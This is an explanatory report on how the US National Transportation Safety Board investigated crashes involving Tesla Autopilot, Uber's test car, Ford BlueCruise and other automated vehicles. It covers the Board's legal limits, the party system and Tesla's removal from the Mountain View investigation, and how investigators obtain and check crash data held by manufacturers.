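# How transportation safety boards investigated crashes of automated vehicles

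## How a safety board investigates, and the crashes covered here

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or the Board) is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It covers accidents in the air and on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. In 2016 it began investigating a crash near Williston, Florida, that killed a Tesla driver who had been using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. It has since investigated a series of crashes in which software was steering, or in which investigators first had to establish whether it was. The latest involved a Tesla that ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026.

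Investigators can explain much of an ordinary road crash from skid marks, wreckage and witnesses. When software shares the driving, they also need to know what the sensors detected and how the software used that information. Much of that evidence is in records that only the manufacturer can read.

### What the Board may and may not do

The NTSB dates from 1967 and takes its mandate from the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It does not assign fault or blame, and says so in a standard notice at the front of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The notice is based on section 831.4 in title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which defines NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". They have no plaintiff or defendant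 and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. The Board may name a driver or a company in its statement of probable cause to explain how the crash happened, but the statement has no legal force against them.

Congress backed this up in title 49, section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code, which bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The Board's own regulations, in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguish this report, which contains the probable cause, from the factual reports that individual investigators write. The Board does not object if a court admits the factual reports. A family suing a carmaker can therefore show a jury the speed that investigators recovered from the car, but not the Board's conclusion about why the car crashed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a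 helicopter case in which a federal court in Washington state threw out both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

Police and prosecutors handle any crimes involved in a crash. After one of the two Ford crashes that the Board reported on in March 2026, Philadelphia prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday described that case as still pending while the safety inquiry went ahead.

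The Board's investigators can enter the scene, take possession of wreckage and subpoena evidence, including personal phones. They alone decide when and how anyone tests that evidence. Their investigation takes priority over that of any other federal agency unless officials suspect a crime. But the Board cannot write vehicle rules, order a recall or make anyone adopt its recommendations.

The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate. The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents, but only "selected" highway ones. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* reports that the agency handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in all other modes combined. Because the NTSB chose the automated-vehicle crashes it has investigated, they can show in detail how a system failed, but not how often such systems crash.

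### The Tempe investigation from launch to recommendations

Every NTSB investigation goes through the same stages, although they overlap. The investigation of the Tempe crash, on the night of 18 March 2018, is a good example because so many of its records are public.

The Board learned of the crash the next day and sent investigators from its Office of Highway Safety, who examined highway and vehicle factors, Uber's operations, human performance and onboard recorders. The Board does not always learn of crashes this quickly. It heard about the two Ford crashes 19 and 30 days after they happened. It learned of the Williston crash more than seven weeks after it happened, and only because another agency had opened an inquiry.

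An investigator-in-charge runs the case, and each specialist leads a working group on one subject. The NTSB says these groups also include people from the "parties", outside organisations that it admits to an investigation for their technical knowledge. At Tempe the parties were Uber's self-driving unit (the Advanced Technologies Group), two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department.

The Board usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month of a crash, giving basic facts but no cause. It published the preliminary report on the Katy crash of 19 June 2026 on 15 July. The agency usually estimates that a final report will take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

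Most of the evidence ends up in the factual reports. The head of each group writes one, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and it goes into the public docket, the published file of evidence behind the investigation. One NTSB factual report from Tempe covers Uber's operations, including how the company hired and trained the people who sat in its test cars. Uber's head of system safety was in the group that worked on it. These documents often become public before the Board has ruled. For example, AP (2019) was reporting on the Tempe files, released on 5 November 2019, two weeks before the Board met. The Board sometimes also holds an investigative hearing, where it takes evidence in public but does not deliberate.

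Staff then analyse the evidence, reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report with a proposed probable cause. In smaller cases, the director of the relevant office can approve it. In larger ones, the Board Members, whom the president appoints, debate the draft and vote on it at a public meeting. The text is provisional until they vote. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019) is a draft of the testimony that the Board's chairman was to give the Senate the day after the meeting on the Tempe crash. Its passages on that crash are in red boxes because the Members might still change them.

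The Members adopted the Tempe report on 19 November 2019, twenty months after the crash. Members may also file their own statements. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg filed one six days later, in which he agreed with the result but argued that the crash had been predictable and was not an "accident".

The report contained six recommendations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to the state of Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The Board sends each recipient a formal letter and its staff track the response, sometimes for years, but it has few ways to press for action beyond publicity and persistence. In 2017 the Board asked the US Department of Transportation to define what data investigators need from a car with automated controls. In March 2026, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*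 (2026), the report on the two Ford crashes, closed that request as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced it with a new one.

### The other agency: NHTSA

The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. It writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. The NTSB looks for the causes of a particular crash, whether they involve the driver, the road, the company or the government. A NHTSA defect investigation examines whether every vehicle of a given type carries an unreasonable risk.

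NTSB and NHTSA can investigate the same crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the Board learned of the Williston crash when NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016 into the automatic braking and Autopilot systems of Tesla's Model S and Model X. The Board then began its own inquiry, centred on how the driver had used Autopilot. In 2026 NHTSA opened a "special crash" investigation of the Katy crash alongside the Board's. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, counted 46 such NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology in the past decade. He also reported that the agency had recently stepped up a separate defect investigation into how Tesla's software performs in fog and other poor visibility, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

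Federal agencies share facts with the Board but have no part in deciding probable cause. This leaves the Board free to criticise the regulator, which it often does. Landsberg's statement on Tempe included the line "It's time for NHTSA to live up to its stated goals".

### Levels of automation and the sensors behind them

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and NHTSA uses the same scale. The most important boundary here is between Level 2 and the levels above it.

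A Level 2 system, or partial driving automation, steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must constantly watch the road and take over whenever the system cannot handle a situation. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must supervise.

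An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Levels 3 to 5. It is designed to do the whole driving task, including watching for hazards, within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions it is intended for. A company may still put a person in the driver's seat while it develops an ADS. Uber did so at Tempe, where its employee, the operator, was responsible for monitoring the software and stepping in.

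Many cars also have forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to an imminent crash ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes. These systems act only for a moment in an emergency, so they do not count as driving automation on the SAE scale. They still matter to investigators because they may be the last thing that could have prevented a crash.

All these systems depend on sensors that measure different things:

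- **Cameras** record light. They capture lane lines, brake lights, signs and the shapes of objects, but a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the image. Darkness and glare make that harder.
- **Radar** sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives the distance to an object. A shift in the frequency of the echo shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works at night and in fog but gives only a crude outline, and at long range software can confuse a stopped car with a road sign or a bridge.
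- **Lidar** (light detection and ranging) does the same with laser pulses. Thousands of returns build up a precise three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, day or night, though it cannot see colour and heavy rain or fog degrades it.

Engineers usually combine data from several sensors, a process they call fusion. The Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the two BlueCruise crashes each had five radar units and a forward-facing camera, but no lidar. Their automatic emergency braking activates only when the fused camera and radar data give high confidence in a hazard, while their forward collision warning can activate on radar alone if the object is moving. The Fords also had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze and a sensor that measured the force of hands on the steering wheel. Uber's test car had lidar as well as cameras and radar.

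### The crashes

The NTSB investigated ten of the eleven crashes below. HAR or HIR in a report number means a full highway report, and HAB means a shorter brief.

| Date | Place | Vehicle | Automation | Deaths | NTSB report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2016 | Williston, Florida | 2015 Tesla Model S | Level 2 (Autopilot) | 1 | HAR-17/02 |
| 8 Nov 2017 | Las Vegas, Nevada | Navya shuttle | ADS, attendant aboard | 0 | HAB-19/06 |
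| 22 Jan 2018 | Culver City, California | 2014 Tesla Model S | Level 2 (Autopilot) | 0 | HAB-19/07 |
| 18 Mar 2018 | Tempe, Arizona | 2017 Volvo XC90, modified by Uber | ADS under test, operator aboard | 1 | HAR-19/03 |
| 23 Mar 2018 | Mountain View, California | 2017 Tesla Model X | Level 2 (Autopilot) | 1 | HAR-20/01 |
| 1 Mar 2019 | Delray Beach, Florida | 2018 Tesla Model 3 | Level 2 (Autopilot) | 1 | HAB-20/01 |
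| 17 Apr 2021 | Spring, Texas | 2019 Tesla Model S | Autopilot installed; use in question | 2 | Final report, 2023 |
| 2 Oct 2023 | San Francisco, California | Cruise Chevrolet Bolt | ADS, nobody aboard | 0 | None; company-commissioned report |
| 24 Feb 2024 | San Antonio, Texas | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E | Level 2 (BlueCruise) | 1 | HIR-26-02 |
| 3 Mar 2024 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E | Level 2 (BlueCruise) | 2 | HIR-26-02 |
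| 19 Jun 2026 | Katy, Texas | 2025 Tesla Model 3 | Level 2 (Full Self-Driving, Supervised), overridden by the driver | 1 | Preliminary only |

At Williston a lorry turned left across the highway, and the Tesla hit the side of its trailer and passed underneath, losing its roof. Almost the same thing happened at Delray Beach. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the lorry was pulling out of a farm's access road when the car hit it at 69 mph. Both car drivers died.

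In Culver City, a Tesla hit the back of a fire engine stopped on the motorway, and nobody was hurt. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph at night hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died.

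The Mountain View Tesla steered out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. At Spring, a Tesla left a residential road, hit a tree and caught fire, and both people inside died. NTSB (2021) established that someone had been in the driver's seat. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the Katy driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The car went through a junction and into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside.

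The other three involved automated driving systems. In Las Vegas, a reversing lorry bumped the shuttle at low speed on the shuttle's first day of service. In Tempe, Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

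## The party system and Tesla's removal from the Mountain View investigation

Tesla was a party to the Mountain View investigation for less than three weeks. Parties agree to conditions in order to take part in an investigation, and Tesla broke one by publishing its own account of the crash. On 12 April 2018 the NTSB announced that it had removed the company.

### Who may be a party, and on what terms

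The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties for each case. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the choice to organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and which can send qualified technical staff. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part, and only in aircraft cases, so a carmaker takes part by invitation.

Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which comes with guidance that excludes executives without technical expertise and, except in extremely rare circumstances, outside consultants. The company also names a coordinator senior enough to answer investigators' requests with little need for higher approval.

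Party representatives sign an agreement to follow the investigators' instructions and to withhold nothing relevant to the accident. Since 2017, the regulations have also required a company that reviews its own procedures because of a crash to tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings.

Tesla broke the condition on publicity. Until the Board adopts its final report, only NTSB staff may release findings, and they may release only verified facts. Parties may not offer opinions or analysis outside the investigation, and they can be removed for giving investigative information to the media at any time. Their representatives may brief colleagues who need the information to fix a safety problem, but need the investigator-in-charge's approval to circulate it more widely within the company. NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), a revision of the Board's rules, justifies these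 limits on the grounds that early releases can be wrong or incomplete, take effort to correct, and can damage public confidence in the investigation.

People who hold legal positions or represent claimants or insurers may not represent a party. Party representatives certify in writing that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. The Board investigates why a crash happened, whereas lawyers and insurers want to know who will pay for it and would use a place in the investigation to build a case. Claimants have challenged the rule, arguing that investigators spoil evidence when they take engines and wreckage apart. According to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, the courts upheld the exclusion in *Graham v. Teledyne* (1986) and other cases because the Board does not determine civil liability. Families' lawyers can obtain the factual material later.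 The rule also excludes the company's lawyers, but the company still has engineers in the investigation, while the family usually has no representative.

In return, a party learns the facts early. Its engineers join the working groups, sign the notes taken at the scene and can write objections on them. If they dispute a draft factual report, the NTSB specialist who leads the group makes the final decision. A party may then propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations, which go into the public docket. Before 2017 anyone could submit such proposals, but the revised rules allow only parties to. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, parties take no part in the analysis or the writing of the report, and they cannot speak to the Members at the public meeting.

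### Why the Board needs the manufacturer

The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover every mode of transport, and it relies on the parties to its investigations to supplement its staff. When it investigates automated vehicles, it also needs the manufacturer's help to interpret the evidence, because a subpoena can obtain a carmaker's files but not the software or engineers needed to decode them.

For example, in the second Ford investigation, the NTSB wanted to know whether the car's driver-monitoring camera could mistake a driver looking at a phone for one looking at the road. In November 2024, its investigators went to a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, and sat a man of similar height to the Philadelphia driver in an identical model. Ford simulated the camera's operating conditions and connected a display to its module, so that investigators could see where the system estimated the man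 was looking. The tools were not commercially available and the process was Ford's own, so the Board could not have seen the camera's output without Ford.

### The dispute of March and April 2018

The Mountain View crash on Friday 23 March 2018 killed the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple. The NTSB sent two investigators on 27 March and wrote on Twitter that it did not yet know whether an automated system had been on. According to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), a chronology by Bloomberg, Tesla wrote in a blog post the same day that it had not been able to retrieve the car's logs and that a damaged highway barrier had made the crash more severe. Tesla added that, out of respect for the family's privacy, it would share nothing more until the investigation was over.

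Three days later, in a post late on 30 March, Tesla added that Autopilot had been on and that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Tesla also claimed in the post that Huang had had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres, and that he had received several visual warnings and one audible one "earlier in the drive".

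On 1 April an NTSB spokesman told reporters that the agency was "unhappy" with the release. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day that he had a lot of respect for the NTSB, but that it was an advisory body and did not regulate cars. He added that Tesla would always immediately release critical crash data affecting public safety.

Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, then spoke to Musk by telephone on 6 April. According to the Board's letter to Musk six days later (NTSB, 2018), Sumwalt pointed out that Tesla's representative had signed the party agreement, said the earlier release had breached it, and warned that the Board typically revokes party status when a party breaks the rules; Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party.

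Around 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued a third statement. According to Fortune's *Tesla blames driver in latest fatal Model X crash* (2018), the company claimed that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that exact spot and had used it there anyway. Tesla concluded that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". It also denied any moral or legal liability.

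The third statement is a good example of what the publicity rule is meant to prevent. In March Tesla had said the warnings came earlier in the drive. Here it left that out, so a reader could easily suppose that the car had warned Huang about the barrier. Tesla also described only the driver's part in the crash. The Board later found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang, probably distracted by a phone game, had not responded.

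The NTSB learned of the statement on 11 April, and that day Sumwalt and the agency's managing director, Dennis Jones, told Musk by telephone that the Board had revoked Tesla's party status. According to the letter of 12 April, the Board did so because Tesla had not consulted the NTSB and because its statement was incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause. The Board's press release of the same day, which *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018) reproduces in full, described party status as "a privilege".

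Tesla maintained that it had left voluntarily, but it gave two different dates. Late on Wednesday 11 April it emailed reporters a statement beginning "Today, Tesla withdrew", quoted in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018). On Thursday it issued another, printed in full in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018), which said it had chosen to withdraw "On Tuesday", before the third statement went out. The Board's account is better supported. Sumwalt's letter dates each call and mentions no notice of withdrawal, and Tesla conceded on Thursday that the NTSB had told it the week before that further statements would end its party status.

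Tesla's more serious objection was to staying silent until the final report while others made what it called misleading claims about Autopilot. It also accused the Board of releasing partial information itself and of caring more about headlines than safety, and it promised a complaint to Congress. Sumwalt replied that nothing in the agreement prevents a company from acting quickly against a threat to public safety. The rules support this, since a party can repair its product and can warn customers once the investigator-in-charge has approved the text. But a party cannot argue publicly about the cause, as Tesla did in its third statement.

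The Board rarely removes parties from its investigations. Its press release listed two earlier cases. In 2009 it removed the air traffic controllers' union from the investigation of a mid-air collision over the Hudson River, and in 2014 it removed both the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from the investigation of a crash in Birmingham, Alabama. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in KAXE's *NTSB* (2018), reported that UPS and the pilots' union had each commented publicly on the circumstances of that crash.

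Tesla had no formal way to contest the decision. When the Board revised its rules in 2017, several organisations had asked for a set procedure for removals, and United Airlines had proposed a hearing before an outsider such as a federal judge. The Board refused, calling removal "a tool of last resort" and saying that it does not take away any right that would entitle a party to a hearing.

### What changed afterwards

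Tesla lost its place in the working groups, its chance to correct the draft factual reports and its right to propose a probable cause. It might also not see some of the evidence until it was made public. But it was free to defend Autopilot as vigorously as it liked, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2018).

The Board's press release stated that it still expected Tesla, as the car's manufacturer, to answer its requests. Tesla had promised in its Wednesday statement to continue giving technical assistance, and the Board could still use a subpoena. The Board eventually got the logs. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB's summary of the case, uses performance data "downloaded from the Tesla" to establish that Autopilot had been steering. The summary does not include whether Tesla's engineers had decoded the data or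 whether Tesla had seen any of the draft report. Tesla had no right to see the draft. Airlines had asked the Board to show parties its draft final reports, but the 2017 revision left that to the Board's discretion, even for parties in good standing.

The revocation applied only to the Mountain View investigation. Tesla remained a party to the Culver City investigation and to another into a battery fire that followed a Model X crash into a house in Lake Forest, California, in August 2017. The revocation also did not bar Tesla from later investigations, because the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties for each one.

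A manufacturer can also help an investigation without being a party. In San Antonio, the parties were Ford and the city's police. Honda, which had built the car that the Ford hit, was not a party, but Board chair Jennifer Homendy thanked it in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* for helping to inspect the wreck. A company outside the party system mainly gives up influence over the factual record and early access to it.

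Uber and Ford kept that influence as parties, and the Board still criticised both. In its Tempe report, it faulted Uber's safety culture. Ford was a party to both 2024 cases, yet the Board named Ford's failure to integrate its speed-management system properly with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in Philadelphia, and addressed two of six new recommendations to the company. At Mountain View, where it had removed Tesla as a party, the Board listed Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause. The Tempe, Philadelphia and Mountain View crashes differ too much to show whether party status softens a report, but it does not protect a company from blame in the ordinary sense of the word.

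### Can a party shape the inquiry into its own product?

When the Board revised its rules, the National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, which speaks for victims' families, objected to a perceived conflict of interest in a process "dominated by industry representatives who have a strong economic interest in the outcomes". It asked the Board to balance them by admitting family organisations as parties. It also asked the Board to publish the names of everyone taking part, their groups and who wrote up each meeting.

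The Board denied that any conflict existed. It replied that its investigations are factual and have no legal consequences, and that parties only help gather facts, while its own staff analyse them and the Board decides the probable cause. It also declined to treat family organisations as technical experts, and pointed to the division of the agency that keeps relatives informed.

This reply is partly convincing, because the Members do decide alone and the public can inspect what a party proposes to them. But the analysis depends on the facts that the groups collect, and courts can admit the factual reports, so a company has reasons to care about how those reports are worded. The Board is also not wholly separate from the industries it investigates. John DeLeeuw, its newest Member in March 2026, came from American Airlines and had been a party coordinator himself, which Homendy presented as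 useful experience. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the Board's aviation work, recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it.

In aviation investigations, the parties can check one another, a safeguard that these road crash investigations mostly lacked. In the 2014 case, the airline and its pilots' union were both parties, and each had the knowledge and motive to challenge the other. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the only party besides Ford was a police force, which probably could not check how Ford decoded its own data.

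The investigators had to do that checking themselves. In the Dearborn test, Ford ran the equipment, but NTSB staff chose where the man should look and matched the camera's view to an image saved in the Philadelphia crash. The result was unfavorable to Ford because the system recorded the man as watching the road when he was looking at a phone held up in front of him. With this kind of test, investigators can check only what they think to test. For records they do not know exist, they depend on the company's signed promise to withhold nothing.

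## Getting crash data from the vehicle and its manufacturer

A car with driver assistance can store several separate records of a crash on different computers. Carmakers set up most of these records to improve their own products, so the records differ in what they contain, how long they are kept, and who can read them. US federal rules cover only the event data recorder, and do not require it to store anything about automation. For other data, the NTSB depends on what the manufacturer chose to record and on its help in reading the data.

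### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) saves a car's speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. In the two Fords it was part of the airbag control module, which starts saving when it detects a sharp change in speed. Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, issued in 2006, covers EDRs in light vehicles built since September 2012. It does not require carmakers to fit an EDR, but any they do fit must store a set list of data, and the carmaker must ensure that a tool for retrieving the data is commercially available. Police can therefore read an EDR without the carmaker's help. NTSB's report on the Ford crashes cites a NHTSA estimate that 99.5 percent of 2021 passenger vehicles had EDR capability.

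In both Ford cases, the police downloaded the EDR data themselves. Each recording covered the last five seconds before impact and showed a nearly steady speed with no braking or evasive steering. In Philadelphia, the state police also downloaded data from the Hyundai that the Ford hit, which showed that the Hyundai was standing still with its engine idling and its front wheels turned left. The Toyota in front of the Hyundai had saved no crash data, probably because its ignition was off. The Honda in San Antonio, built in 1999, was too old for investigators to download its data.

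An EDR that meets only the federal minimum does not show whether a person or a computer was driving. In its 2017 Williston report, NTSB noted this about the rule's 15 data elements, which were by then more than a decade old. Ford had voluntarily added a few data items about automatic emergency braking (AEB). They showed that AEB was on in both cars and never commanded braking, so investigators could rule out that the drivers had disabled it.

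### Logs that only the manufacturer can read

The Tesla that crashed at Williston had no EDR and was not required to have one. One of its computers continually wrote data to a removable memory card, which typically kept everything for the life of the car. The log included steering angle, pedal positions, speed, the state of the automated systems and the distance to any vehicle ahead. The computer stored some of these at a fixed rate and others only when they changed, and it marked each entry with the GPS time.

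The car uploaded its log to Tesla from time to time. Data recorded after the last upload existed only on the car, and someone had to force another upload, connect maintenance equipment or remove the memory card to recover it. Tesla sent staff to Ocala to help the Florida Highway Patrol download the data. Tesla then gave the NTSB 53 variables and the text of 42 kinds of error message, covering the 42 hours before the crash.

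This was far more than an EDR would have held. Investigators could see that the driver had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision, to set the cruise speed to 74 mph. They could also time the collision to a tenth of a second from the fault codes it caused. But Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the speeds and the turns. The memory card also held images from the car's camera, but they had no timestamps and matched an earlier, unrelated event.

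No commercial tool could read the log, so investigators relied on Tesla and its software to retrieve and interpret the data. The Board concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer. This matters most when investigators draw conclusions from what is missing from the data. For example, the log contained no sign that the car's software had identified the lorry, and investigators needed Tesla to tell them what such a sign would have looked like.

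Investigators faced the same problem at Mountain View in 2018. Teslarati reported that they had recovered two components from the wreck, the restraint control module (which manages the airbags) and the infotainment module. An NTSB spokesman told reporters that the agency would download the data from them with Tesla and the California Highway Patrol. According to Fortune (2018), Tesla stored data on the car in a proprietary format that only the company could access, and investigators also needed its cooperation to get the data that the car had transmitted. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the NTSB, said that this "makes a challenging investigation more so". It also meant that outsiders could not check the details from the log that Tesla published on 30 March.

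A crash can also destroy a vehicle's log, which is why airliners carry recorders built to survive crashes. In the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, fire destroyed the Tesla's onboard storage device and damaged its restraint control module, which the NTSB sent to its recorder laboratory.

### Uber's data and the check against Volvo's

Uber's test car in Tempe recorded much more than a production car does, because its engineers needed the data to develop the software. According to NTSB's report, Uber gave investigators data covering the trip from the preparations in its garage through the car's 39 minutes on public roads. The data included each object that the automated driving system detected, its classification and predicted path, and what the car planned and did in response. At the investigators' request, Uber also produced a playback of the sensor and motion data leading up to the crash, and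 the investigators used the sensor output to build a timeline. There was also video from the system's own cameras and from a separate set that Uber had installed to monitor its fleet, including one facing the operator, as well as a recording of what was displayed on the tablet that the operator used to log events.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had modified. Volvo's factory modules were still running, and they kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Investigators compared the vehicle's motion in Uber's and Volvo's records and found them consistent.

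Volvo's modules held no data on what Uber's system had detected, so the Board could not use them to check the software's perception. Volvo's own driver-assistance module had recorded nothing because Uber's system switched off Volvo's driver-assistance features whenever it was driving. Video confirmed where the pedestrian was, but only for about the last two seconds. The Board had to rely on Uber's log alone for the software's classifications and predictions, though there is little reason to doubt the log, since it was very damaging to Uber. The log also left one small question open, because a slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

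### What the Fords recorded and what they missed

By 2024 Ford was storing much more data than the law required, and it helped investigators as a party to both cases. The data from its cars still left large gaps in the evidence.

| Record | What it stored | Who retrieved it | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module (includes the EDR) | Speed, pedals, steering and seat belt for 5 seconds before impact | Police | Complete | Complete |
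| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze, pedals, steering and one photo of the driver; 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after | Ford, with its supplier | Complete | Complete |
| BlueCruise module | System status, detected vehicles, warnings and road images; 2 seconds before impact and 3.8 seconds after | Ford | Nothing | Recorded, but the last 2.8 seconds were invalid |
| Telematic One | Speed, location and BlueCruise status, once a second | Ford | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
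| Telematic Two | Whether the driver was looking at the road, and any alerts, whenever these changed | Ford | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact |

Ford's driver-monitoring module processes images from the camera that tracks the driver's gaze. It saves data only if BlueCruise is on and something triggers it, such as the airbag module or hard braking. Ford had to obtain a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier to retrieve and decrypt the data for the NTSB.

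The BlueCruise module matters most for understanding the automation because it stores what the camera and radar detected and how confident the system was. In San Antonio it saved nothing about the crash, so investigators did not have its images of the road ahead or its record of whether any sensor had detected the stopped Honda and whether the forward collision warning had activated. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost the electrical power it needed to store data. Police photographs and body-camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power, though the module itself could still have lost its supply. The NTSB could not establish why the module had failed.

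In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before impact. At 71 mph a car covers about 210 feet in that time. A Hyundai Genesis had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, and two seconds of data were not enough to show whether it had hidden them from the Ford until the last moment. The module also saved six road images, one a second, at only 120 by 160 pixels. In the image from one second before impact, investigators could not tell whether the stopped car's tail lights were on or just reflecting the Ford's headlights. The module logged a request for a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, but not whether the driver received it.

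Ford's cars did not record some information. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit that the car detects. The NTSB criticised how Ford had combined this feature with BlueCruise, but no record in the Philadelphia car showed whether the feature was on or what speed limit the car had detected. The NTSB also got no data from the module behind the central touchscreen, because commercially available equipment could not read it.

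The last two rows of the table are telematics, data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep using it. Telematic One records continuously on motorways Ford has approved for hands-free driving, and uploads depend on signal strength. Telematic Two covers a random sample of cars. Ford uses both to evaluate its system and did not design them to capture crashes, but they cover more of the time before a crash than the modules in the car do. Investigators learned from Telematic Two that the San Antonio driver had received alerts to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The driver-monitoring module held only the last five seconds.

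Police had extracted the airbag data and Ford had extracted the rest, so investigators could compare some of the data from the two sources. In the Philadelphia crash, the airbag module recorded an impact speed of 72.4 mph and the BlueCruise module recorded 72.3 mph. The close match makes the readings more credible, although both modules may take their speed from the same sensors. Investigators had no such comparison for the data on BlueCruise itself. The NTSB wrote that, without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could have determined even whether the system was on.

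### Crashes that the manufacturer does not hear about

Ford learned of both crashes from outside sources rather than its own data. It heard about the San Antonio crash on 8 March 2024, 13 days after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners that Ford staff monitor. It heard about the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB on 4 April, a month after it happened. Two days before that, a state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

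The Philadelphia car's emergency-call feature, 911 Assist, started dialling about two seconds after impact and got through about seven minutes later. The automated message would have told the operator that a Mach-E had been in a frontal crash and that its airbags had deployed. The NTSB could not confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services had received the call, and Ford suggested it might have gone to a centre across the river in New Jersey. Ford also received data from the call, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise had been on. In San Antonio, 911 Assist made no call, probably because it is off by default and the driver had not turned it on.

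These delays also affect federal crash reporting. In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and at least one other condition was met: someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. At the time of the Ford crashes, companies had one day to report the most serious cases. Since June 2025 they have had five days for all reportable Level 2 crashes. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash, so Ford complied with the order when it reported the San Antonio crash on 9 March, two weeks after it happened.

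The order does not require companies to have any means of finding out about crashes, and the number of reports varies widely between them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. Nineteen other carmakers together reported about 430. The most from any one of them was 99, and nine reported fewer than ten each. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83 percent of its reports, while Ford listed it for only two of its 35. One of those two involved a Ford test vehicle, and in the other, according to its description, the driver had told Ford about the crash.

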